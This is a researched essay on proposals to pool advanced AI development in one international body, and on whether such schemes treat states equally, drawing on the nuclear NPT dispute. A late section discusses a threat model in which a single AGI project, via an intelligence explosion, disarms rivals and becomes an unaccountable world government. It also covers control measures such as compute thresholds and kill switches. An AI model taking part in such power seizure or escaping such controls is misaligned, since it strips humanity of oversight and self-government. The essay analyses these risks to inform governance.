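# Pooling Advanced AI Development in One International Body, and Whether That Treats States as Equals

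## Three ways to restrict advanced AI, and the objection that states are treated unequally

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some researchers think the next steps are too dangerous to leave to whoever can afford them, and have proposed international treaties to restrict AI development. The proposals follow three designs. A *universal prohibition* forbids everyone, including international bodies, from developing AI beyond a set limit. A *tiered regime* lets named states continue developing advanced AI while the others agree not to. A *pooled monopoly* forbids every state and company from developing the most advanced AI and assigns that work to a single body that states own jointly.

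The pooled monopoly seems to answer the equality objection, an old complaint that tiered treaties give a few states a right and deny it to everyone else. Some people who raise the objection mean that such a treaty is unjust. Others mean that it is unstable, because the states denied the right will eventually stop complying. Joint ownership seems to address both concerns, since no state keeps the right and every member has a share. How far it does so depends on what the original complaint was, which concerned nuclear weapons.

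### What the treaties would restrict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do with their minds, though definitions vary. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an early proposal for a pooled monopoly, uses the definition in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is a lower bar than "essentially all". Superintelligence, a higher bar than either, is AI far more capable than people across nearly all fields.

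Neither term works well as a legal limit, because nobody can measure a system's abilities before it exists. Regulators therefore usually look at how much computation goes into training, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). A compute threshold is a limit on that amount, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs). By Belfield's figure, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The measure is rough because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to come down over time.

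Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The legal owner of a model and whoever actually possesses it can therefore easily be different parties.

### Three states under three designs

This section uses three hypothetical states as examples. The frontier state, like the United States or China, has companies that train the most capable models. The rich state has money, engineers and data centres with imported chips, but no company at the frontier. The poor state has little of any of these and uses AI made elsewhere.

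Under a universal prohibition, all three states follow the same rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The frontier state's companies would have to stop training runs of a size they have carried out for years. The rich state would give up an ambition to do such training, and the poor state would give up something it had no near prospect of doing. All three would keep today's safe applications, and the ban would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk. The ban has no exceptions because, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), superintelligence built with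 present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever built it and wherever. If that is right, it makes no sense to exempt a responsible government or an international laboratory using the same methods.

Under a tiered regime, the frontier state may continue training, while the rich state and the poor state promise not to, normally in return for something. Belfield's "NPT for AI", named after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, is a similar design that restricts chip exports. Participating states would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that an international agency had found to comply with its safety rules. The supply chain for those chips runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of countries could enforce the arrangement. It would affect the rich state most, and Belfield expects that importers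 such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might chafe at it. The poor state might be unable to afford the chips even if it qualified for them.

Belfield draws a less rigid line between states than a strict tiered regime does, because a state can cross it by changing its conduct. He concedes that critics could still attack it, as they attacked the nuclear treaty, for dividing states into those that may hold a dangerous capability and those that may not.

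Under a pooled monopoly, the frontier state's companies must stop, as they must under a universal prohibition, but the work continues in the common body. The frontier state gives up its lead and receives a share. The rich state gains a share in something it was unlikely to build alone, and the poor state in something it might not even have been able to buy. This comparison depends heavily on what a "share" means, which the nuclear case helps clarify.

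### The treaty behind the objection

People who draft AI treaties borrow openly from nuclear law. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, incorporates some principles of the nuclear treaty. The dispute over that treaty carries over to these AI proposals.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1 July 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state, in Article IX, as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualified were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. A state that tested its first bomb later could never qualify, regardless of its conduct.

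The two classes have different duties. Under Article I, the weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them, but they remain free to make their own. Under Article II, all the other parties promise not to make or acquire any. Under Article III, they also open their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks for diversion to weapons. The weapon states have no such duty. In exchange, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of every party to peaceful nuclear energy. Under Article VI, each party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but the article sets no deadline or penalty.

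India objected before this text was final. The United States and the Soviet Union tabled a joint draft in August 1967, and a month later India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, went through it article by article at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva (*Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*, 1967). The draft mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, and Trivedi saw no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". Other delegates had argued that a fairer treaty was unrealistic. Trivedi answered that realism should apply to all states. If the nuclear powers would not accept limits on themselves, he said, it was just as unrealistic to expect the countries they threatened to be enthusiastic about limits on everyone but those powers. Romania's delegate added that, without disarmament measures, the treaty would "legalize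 the division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear States".

Trivedi asked for a separate article on disarmament, and the final treaty has one, but India still did not join. India was among the 21 states that abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. The IAEA's roll call also lists Argentina, Brazil and France as abstaining.

The word "apartheid" entered the argument in these years. According to IDSA's *NPT@50*, an archival study from an Indian defence institute, India first used the phrase "atomic apartheid" about peaceful nuclear explosions, which were blasts for civil purposes that the United States proposed to supply commercially to countries that could not make the devices themselves. The better-known version came thirty years later, after India's tests of May 1998. Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to the prime minister, described the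 world's differing standards of national security as "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He asked why nuclear weapons would make India dangerous if they made the five safer. He especially resented the parties' decision in 1995 to extend a 25-year treaty indefinitely, which he believed made the two ranks permanent. He said India would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for all.

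A universal prohibition on AI corresponds to the first of Singh's remedies. A pooled monopoly corresponds to neither, though it has a nuclear precedent in the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international ownership of dangerous atomic activities. In 1967 Trivedi recalled that the plan had been unacceptable partly because it would have prohibited national research and development in atomic energy production.

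India's objections to the NPT may not have been entirely sincere. The papers in the IDSA study indicate that the government had decided to reject the treaty before the two superpowers presented their final joint draft in 1968. One official, M. A. Husain, privately doubted that disarmament belonged in a treaty about the spread of weapons, but advised continuing to complain about growing arsenals to "justify our decision not to sign NPT". A committee of senior officials then suggested that India vote for improvements on disarmament while explaining that they did not go far enough. China already had nuclear weapons, and India wanted to keep open the option of building its own.

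India's complaint is accurate whatever its motives, since Article II does bind only one class of state. But a more equal treaty would probably not have won India's signature, because equal terms can remove a government's grievance without changing the security interest behind it. The same caution applies to pooled AI development.

### Equal in law, with privileges

Those who object can appeal to the legal principle of sovereign equality, which means that states have the same basic legal standing regardless of size or wealth. Under Article 2(1) of its Charter, the United Nations is "based on the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". But sovereign equality has never meant that states have the same power inside every institution. The same Charter gives five states permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its substantive decisions.

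The international lawyer Gerry Simpson calls this combination "legalised hegemony". *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (Simpson, 2004) traces how a legal order based on sovereign equality has accommodated great powers since the early nineteenth century, from the Concert of Europe through the League of Nations to the UN. Under Simpson's definition, which *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* repeats, a powerful elite of states has a superior status that minor powers recognise as a political fact. This status gives the elite constitutional privileges, rights and duties, and its members treat one another as rough equals.

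Weaker states agree to legalised hegemony, often because the alternative is an order with no rules for strong states at all. Simpson notes that the Dutch jurist Pieter Kooijmans, who defended legal equality in 1964, still accepted that some inequalities must be written into law if the legal order is to succeed. A defender of unequal votes in an AI body could similarly argue that without them the frontier state would stay out and the body would not exist.

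A jointly owned AI laboratory could easily fit Simpson's definition. Suppose the states that founded it hold permanent seats and a veto. The ban on developing advanced AI outside the laboratory would apply equally to every state, but the founders would still be an elite with constitutional privileges inside it.

### Four questions inside one complaint

Trivedi's 1967 speech made several complaints, each about a different part of the draft. They lead to four questions that can be asked about any AI treaty.

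- **Who may develop?** Trivedi objected that the draft gave the nuclear powers "a licence" to continue production while prohibiting it to others.
- **Who decides?** He called the proposed veto on amendments unwelcome. It survived: under Article VIII of the final treaty, no amendment passes without all the weapon-state parties.
- **Who physically controls the system?** The weapons stayed in the hands of the five, and inspectors went to everybody else. Trivedi wanted controls that were "universal, objective and non-discriminatory", and his proposed cure for a discriminatory inspection article was to strike out the words "non-nuclear-weapon State".
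- **Who benefits?** He warned of a "super-commercial monopoly" in peaceful explosions. Article V of the final treaty promised other parties the benefits at low cost, though without the devices.

Under the NPT, the same five states have the advantage on the first three questions, and on the fourth they remain the suppliers. This is partly why the whole arrangement could be called "nuclear apartheid". A pooled monopoly separates the questions. Its form alone determines who may develop advanced AI, since the common body may and no individual state may, whether frontier or poor.

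The other answers depend on terms that the institution's form does not settle. If each member has one vote, the rich state and the poor state together can overrule the frontier state. If votes are weighted by funding, the frontier state may be able to overrule both. The computers must be in some country, and if its government seized the weights, it could run the model regardless of who legally owned it. The income could be divided equally or by population, need or contribution, and access to the model need not be divided the same way.

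Hausenloy and colleagues propose a body open to every state, but to protect security they suggest "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research". A poor state could then be a full member, bound by the same prohibition as the states leading AI development and entitled to benefits, yet have none of its scientists taking part in that research.

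## The case for one body open to every state

In October 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues published the fullest case for a pooled monopoly with open membership, their proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC).

Their argument for a monopoly starts with timing. Many proposals of that period relied on auditing a model after a company had built it. The three authors think this is too late, because a system's abilities may grow quickly during training and somebody has to be able to stop the run. They point out that governments do not wait for someone to engineer a biological weapon before controlling it. Constant supervision is easiest if dangerous training happens in only one place, so they would move all of it into a central facility and ban it everywhere else.

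### How MAGIC would work

The authors sum up the design in four words: exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

Exclusivity depends on two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", a company could still train a model, but its national government would have to monitor the work closely and audit it regularly. Above the "Horizon Threshold", training would be illegal by default and only MAGIC could do it. The suggested ban on outside training runs applies above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in MIRI's universal prohibition, so both designs would stop the same companies at the same point. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would carry on as before.

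To enforce the ban, each signatory would order the cloud-computing companies on its territory to refuse training runs above the limit. The paper presents this as a modest demand because those companies already track the size of the jobs they run. Signatories would also check one another's enforcement. In the longer term, they would keep track of AI chips, perhaps through a "chip directory", and impose export controls on chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. The controls would apply to states that stayed out and to members that broke the rules.

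In its own work, MAGIC would start from the largest models of the day, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and look for designs that people can understand and keep within limits. It would first try to build a system that matched existing capability and was provably safe, and would move slowly to more capable systems only after that. If it could not show that a system was safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

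A laboratory with competitors would find this order hard to keep. Safer designs will probably be less capable for the same amount of computation, a loss that some researchers call a "safety tax", and a company that accepts it falls behind companies that do not. A monopoly could work more slowly because it would have no competitors. The paper concedes that it has little evidence that the safer designs will work at all. Matching the frontier safely would also take much more work in 2026 than it would have when GPT-4 was the frontier.

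The security rules resemble those of a weapons laboratory. MAGIC would keep its sensitive systems off the internet, vet its scientists, monitor their private lives, and require secrecy under threat of prison. Non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after they left. The authors want a neutral site, such as Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China. They would also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would allow more variety in research but make security harder.

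A treaty would make the project collective. The United States and China might champion it with a first group of supporters, but the group would have to commit early and credibly to letting every other nation take part. Members would share the benefits.

### Why open membership seems to answer the objection

Hausenloy and colleagues did not write their paper as a reply to the equality objection, but it contains most of a reply.

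The case for one body begins with the ban, which would bind the United States as strictly as a country with no AI industry. No state would hold the "licence" that India's delegate objected to in 1967.

Any state could also join, whenever it liked, with no cut-off date like the one in the nuclear treaty.

The paper then compares membership with the present, when a few companies make the important decisions in private. A developing country can do little by itself to restrain those companies, and may suffer some of the worst damage if their systems prove dangerous. As members of MAGIC, states that the race would otherwise have shut out could "meaningfully influence" how AI develops.

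The last step in the argument is that the founders would have little economic reason to ration MAGIC's first results. The authors expect these to be scientific, such as an extension of what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, can do. Sharing such a result with one more country would cost almost nothing and take nothing from the countries that already have it.

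A universal prohibition also puts every state under one rule and can be open to all, so the first two steps are not reasons to prefer MAGIC to a plain ban. Its advantage has to come from influence and benefits. A state with no AI industry gets safety from either design, but under MAGIC it is also supposed to get a say in the research and a share of the results. The paper develops these two parts least.

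### What the paper leaves undecided

The paper gives no voting rule. MAGIC would have to decide whether a system was safe enough to build on, when to lower the thresholds, which results to release, which scientists to admit, and whether a member had broken the rules and should lose its supply of chips. Each decision could favour some states over others. The authors promise influence but do not connect it to any of these decisions, partly because the paper is a short sketch. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which describes a different design, includes a draft treaty in plain English.

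Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not address political feasibility. This omission matters because feasibility and equality are closely linked here. MAGIC looks equal partly because nobody has bargained over it yet. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a small group of other countries would first impose moratoria at home, and that these would grow into the treaty. Countries that go first usually write the rules, and the United States, which would be giving up the most, could ask for extra votes in return.

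MAGIC's narrow participation in research would make access unequal by design. It would choose scientists for their expertise, after checks on security and conflicts of interest, with international representation "as possible". Even researchers from member countries would see findings only after vetting. There is good reason for these limits, because if MAGIC found a way to get the same ability out of a smaller model, someone outside could apply the method to the largest existing models and make them much more powerful.

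Still, the countries with the most AI experts would probably supply most of the staff. The secrecy and non-compete rules would limit what those countries' governments gained from this, provided the scientists obeyed them after going home.

The authors reply that states would have strong reasons to join even without access to the research, because they would get economic benefits and a safer world. That may well be true. The bargain is close to the one in the nuclear treaty, except that a common institution would be the supplier instead of five governments. This is an improvement for a state outside the research only if that state has some control over the institution, which depends on the missing voting rule.

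The point about cheap copying holds for a protein structure or the formula of a drug. It is much weaker for general-purpose AI, which needs chips and electricity every time it runs. It does not apply to profits, since a dollar paid to one member is a dollar less for the others. The authors recognize that MAGIC's later systems could automate a large part of the economy and that the gains would then need "equitable economic distribution", but they propose no formula.

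One of their own precedents, TRIPS, shows the difficulty. They credit this World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property with giving developing countries access to medicines. But it also required most members to grant patents on medicines, which restricted who could legally copy them even though copying was often cheap. Developing countries had to campaign for the Doha Declaration of 2001, which confirmed that they could override those patents to protect public health.

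Open membership would also not be fully voluntary. A state that disliked MAGIC's terms could stay out, but MAGIC's members would then restrict its supply of chips. This makes sense as a way to enforce a ban, because an outsider with enough chips could ignore the ban. But under that pressure, a weak state's signature would not prove that it thought the terms fair.

Critics who object only to a legal privilege to develop AI could therefore accept the design as written, but those who object to control by a few states would need to see the voting rules before deciding whether to accept it.

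### The later versions

Miotti, one of the three authors, soon turned part of the idea into legal language. Article II of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* gives every party identical duties. Besides banning training, parties must prohibit the deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes.

The addition matters for equality because MAGIC's moratorium covers training runs, so the leading companies could apparently keep the models they had already trained, much as the five nuclear powers kept their existing weapons. Article II would require the companies to give up even GPT-4.

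The draft treaty is open to all states and would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, but it does not create the joint body. Article VI obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith towards an agency that would verify compliance, study how to control powerful AI and adjust the thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Article VII also relies on good faith to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world. The moratorium would therefore bind the parties at once, while the agency and the benefits would depend on later talks. India's 1967 complaint about a platitude set against a prohibition applies here too, with the large difference that the moratorium would bind the strongest states along with everyone else if the talks failed.

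*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), written for the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, gave MAGIC more power. It described MAGIC as a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. National governments supervised training between the two thresholds in the original paper, but here MAGIC would set both thresholds and certify the regulators who supervised companies in between. Those companies would have to produce evidence that a system was safe before they built it. MAGIC would also maintain an emergency "kill switch", a system for detecting danger and quickly halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Regulators would test it in regular drills.

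A body with these powers would reach well into its members' industries, which makes control over it more valuable. Miotti and Wasil say it would bring "democratic oversight", but they give no voting rule either. They write that the work could advance once MAGIC's researchers and "world leaders" had compelling evidence of safety, without saying which leaders would have to agree. They are more specific about pressure on outsiders. Members would get access to MAGIC's technical expertise, while states that refused to join could face export controls and sanctions. Their timetable had most of the major AI powers signing a treaty within twelve months of the summit, but no such treaty followed.

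ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti directs, published the next version, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024, with Miotti as lead author according to *The narrow path questions and answers* (2024). This version starts with a halt, Phase 0, in which countries would pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions strong enough to keep those controls in place despite rivalry between states. In Phase 2, scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and build safe systems, as a foundation for transformative AI under human control.

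The plan includes an international laboratory called GUARD. In an online discussion of it, one reader saw the core idea as a variant of an "Intelligence Manhattan Project" with a ban on competitors and more attention to international stability. Someone also suggested that GUARD could win over the industry by selling stock and subscriptions. Selling stock would give private investors a stake in a body whose appeal to poorer countries is that states own it together.

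For its first two decades, *A Narrow Path* would seem to most states much like a universal prohibition, the policy Miotti was openly calling for by 2026. Delaying superintelligence would also delay any dispute over who should share in it. But states that joined mainly for the benefits would have to wait a generation for the largest ones.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, has developed the idea separately. Its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a general convention with separate protocols for particular dangers. The convention would confine very high-risk AI development to an international joint laboratory. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) considered the design of such a laboratory for the same institute in *A Joint International AI Lab*.

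*Harnessing AI*, a proposal for an open coalition of states, addresses how votes would be distributed, which MAGIC leaves open. The United States and China could join at any stage, but each one's participation would stay suspended until the other joined, so that neither could dominate the coalition alone. The two superpowers, and states that joined early, would get "significant temporary economic and voting advantages". The proposal is presented as a remedy for unequal representation, yet it gives the superpowers extra votes, at least at first. This is a small piece of evidence about what happens when someone tries to settle the question MAGIC leaves open.

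### Support for shared research and support for a monopoly

The best-known supporter of joint development is Demis Hassabis. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. "I think so," he answered. He then described an old hope of "setting up an international CERN equivalent for AI", where the best minds in the world would take the final steps to AGI together, with philosophers, social scientists and economists involved. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter.

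If every company paused and a common laboratory carried on, that laboratory would have a monopoly in practice, though Hassabis did not ask for a legal one. He said that a pause would need the whole world to agree "at least on some kind of minimum standards", which is much less than a ban on all outside work. He also called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment". Wright observed that Hassabis risked little by answering this way, because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. Hassabis also spoke of gathering the best minds, but he did not mention states owning the laboratory or voting in it.

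His more detailed proposals later in the year were different. In July he called for a standards body led by the United States, as reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry polices its own brokers. It would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary, but companies would still develop the models.

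In August Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) reported that he used the change to press for independent oversight of the most powerful models and discussed the idea with the heads of other AI laboratories. He has expressed hope for shared research and backed outside vetting as a policy, but one country would initially lead the vetting body he prefers. This record does not establish that he supports MAGIC.

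Some of the confusion comes from the comparison with CERN, which people use for both ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, as projects that control a technology by concentrating it in one place. But no treaty forbids another country to build a particle collider or a fusion reactor. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves say ITER is unique because no single nation could replicate something so costly and complex. Several companies can already afford to train advanced AI, so a "CERN for AI" without a ban on developing it elsewhere would be one more laboratory competing with them, jointly owned by its members.

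The polls that Miotti and Wasil cite also need careful reading. In a survey of British voters commissioned by ControlAI, 78 per cent supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI and 74 per cent wanted the government to prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". Neither result shows whether the public wants an international body to have the sole right to try to build superhuman AI. A watchdog inspects other people's work and need not develop AI itself. Preventing superhuman AI is the aim of a universal prohibition, whereas MAGIC would eventually build such systems if it could show that they were safe.

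Some advocates of joint development would open it to far fewer states. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that both countries would do better to back the world's best AI laboratory together than to race each other. This might reduce the danger of a race, but every other state would depend on what the two decided to share. Belfield proposes a partnership between governments and companies, led by the United States and limited to its allies.

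China, a powerful sponsor, is behind the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which offers open membership without a monopoly. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), which compares the new body with other AI institutions, finds that China's plans for AI governance stress openness, equality, respect for sovereignty and wider access to the technology. Of the initiatives it covers, only WAICO and an earlier Chinese one combine universal membership with this emphasis on sovereignty and development. The study says the approach is to build the widest possible coalition and accept "normative thinness as the price of breadth", meaning that members agree on few binding principles. MAGIC would ask the same states to accept a strict ban and foreign checks on how they enforced it. A state that wants access to AI and a voice in its governance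 can get some of both from WAICO without giving up the right to develop its own.

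## The case for a coalition in which the leading state holds most votes

In proposing MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues started from the danger of advanced AI and asked what kind of body could contain it, but they did not specify a voting rule. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a pooled monopoly that would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes. He assumes that no such body will exist unless the United States wants to join, and asks how much control other countries could still get.

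Forethought, a research group, published the plan in January 2026. MacAskill calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. He presents it as a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. He has become more hesitant about any international AGI project since first writing it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to produce safe AI than he did before.

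### The terms of "Intelsat for AGI"

The plan has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply chain for AI chips, which gives them bargaining power. MacAskill leaves out China because he presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. He leaves out Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, to make China more likely to join later. China and Taiwan could both buy in as ordinary members, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei.

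Votes follow equity, and founders pay in proportion to the equity they receive.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founding members, together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally between countries and half by population | Apparently none, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership |
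| Later buyers, both countries and companies | 23%, on sale in stages | Countries only |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's main text also requires two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) to agree, but the draft treaty in his appendix omits this condition.

The draft treaty counts the following as major decisions:

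- which company gets the contract to develop AGI
- limits on the AI's "constitution", the written principles that its developers train it to follow
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- whether to turn away a would-be member that can pay and accepts the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
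- enforcement of the body's agreements

For example, the other founders could use their say over the constitution to refuse to approve an AI loyal to one country or one person. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that most of the value of an international project comes from giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions, and that the United States can run everything else from day to day.

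The list omits the body's power to change the compute threshold above which nobody may train without its approval. This power matters a great deal to other countries. Unless members treated a new threshold as an amendment, a simple majority would seem to be enough to set one, and the United States could tighten or relax the ban on every other country by itself.

The threshold would start at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit and about fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4. A member could train a larger model only with the body's approval and under oversight to verify that it was not giving the model the ability to automate much of AI research. MacAskill worries most about that ability because AI that does AI research can help build its own successors. His ban therefore leaves companies far more room to train models than MAGIC's does.

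The ban would also apply to countries that never signed. To be in good standing, a non-member must verifiably keep to the threshold and not commit cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return it gets a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the body's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that breaks the conditions loses all AI-related trade.

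The body would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. Unlike MAGIC, which would move slowly from the beginning, MacAskill's project would aim to build a large lead so that it could slow down later, at the most dangerous points, when even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. He accepts that AGI would probably arrive sooner as a result.

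He calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says he is not happy about it. He defends it on the grounds that it may be the only feasible way to stop a single country from making every decision.

### Whether the alternative is American control alone

The case for giving the leading state most of the votes depends partly on whether the United States would join. MacAskill says the plan would let it "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly it largely controls. The United States would also share the costs, attract foreign researchers who might not want to help build a purely American AGI, and get first claim on the best chips.

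Other countries could add some pressure. In the 1960s the United States had all the satellite technology it needed, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out, but for AI it depends on TSMC and on the Dutch company ASML, which makes equipment for chip factories. MacAskill suggests that other democracies form a bloc before opening talks with Washington. The bloc could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, close its markets to American AI or start a rival project. He thinks these threats need not be very credible, because the bloc would be asking for so little. But the plan excludes Taiwan from the founders, which weakens the bloc because TSMC's factories are among the few things the United States cannot replace.

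How much American leaders would concede depends on what they expect from AI. If they see it as a technology on the scale of electricity, the main attraction of a joint project is sharing the cost. If they expect AI to improve itself very rapidly, they might make much larger concessions. MacAskill thinks the second view would make the project more likely to happen, but that leaders are more likely to hold the first.

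If the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, countries such as Kenya and Brazil have good reason to prefer Intelsat for AGI. They would give up the right to train very large models, but they were unlikely to use that right. In return, the United States would have only partial control of the most important decisions, and they would receive some equity and a promise about their sovereignty.

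The plan compares less favourably if other outcomes are realistic. MacAskill lists two, a project led by the United Nations and regulated private development. He thinks a UN project would be more legitimate but less feasible. He is much less sure that his plan is better than regulated private development, because a central project could concentrate power and make worse decisions.

As an alternative, Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development with companies, encourage people around the world to buy shares in them, and protect those shares from seizure. He argues that this would be more inclusive and practical than an Intelsat-style body, especially if AGI is close. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes another alternative, "Plan A", which starts with an agreement between the United States and China and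 later brings in every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies while the others verified what it was doing.

Nobody has tried either proposal, and American control may still be the most likely outcome. But an excluded country should compare Intelsat for AGI with the best arrangement it could realistically get. For most countries, control by the United States alone is close to the worst arrangement.

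### How an AI project could become a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar give another reason why he cares so much about who controls the project.

The argument for such a coalition assumes that developers will learn how to make AGI follow the principles they give it. Somebody in the first successful project must then choose those principles, interpret them in unclear cases and decide when to change them. The project's governing board is the obvious body to do this. It would control the behaviour of the project's AI systems and of any later systems they helped to build.

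The next step is an "intelligence explosion", in which AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows. The project could then automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. Nobody could overrule the project's board, even though nobody would have chosen it to govern the world. The board might choose to hand power back, for instance by publishing the AI's weights.

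The argument depends on AI progress being very fast, lasting a long time and staying inside one project. MacAskill and Hadshar consider an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but they also list outcomes in which progress slows or competitors soon catch up. They say the risk of an accidental world government makes their recommendations more attractive, but don't claim that the recommendations are right all things considered.

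Sharing the project among several governments does not reduce that risk, and the two authors think sharing may increase it. If one state ran the project, others could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they got access to the model. If the countries that made the equipment had already joined, the states still outside would have less leverage. A coalition thus removes some outside checks on the project, so its members have to create new ones within it.

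A footnote in the version of *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) posted for discussion gives a simple model of those internal checks. Suppose that the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of being inclined towards authoritarian rule at any given time. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance that all of them are so inclined is 0.2ⁿ, which is 20 per cent for one leader and 0.16 per cent for four.

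The calculation treats each leader as independent, but the same political mood can bring similar leaders to power in several countries at once. A reader replied to MacAskill and Hadshar that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. National elections could then become contests over the global project, and a coalition of democracies could fail all at once.

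The result also depends on the voting rule. If six founders must agree to change the AI's constitution, *n* is at least six and the risk becomes tiny. For ordinary decisions in Intelsat for AGI, *n* is one and the risk is still 20 per cent. The model therefore supports a long list of major decisions and a strict rule on founders' consent, but it doesn't support giving one state a majority.

### Why a coalition of democracies

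Forethought gives three reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies to a body that represents everyone. The most practical is that the United States would have to give up too much power in a global democracy, so pushing for one could result in no international project.

The next reason is moral diversity. MacAskill and Hadshar want the people in charge to hold many different moral views, so that at least some of them are thoughtful and they have to compromise. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people represented by 10⁸, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten, so the further gain looks small. They add that neither arrangement would represent future people, animals or digital minds. This may be a fair way to estimate how many outlooks a body contains, but the equality objection is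 about the people left out, who by this estimate are about nine in ten of the world's population.

The third reason, which the paper presents as the most controversial, is that a global body might be more open to authoritarian rule. The paper cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent. The survey is weak evidence for this concern because it asked people about government at home, not about how their country should vote in a shared institution.

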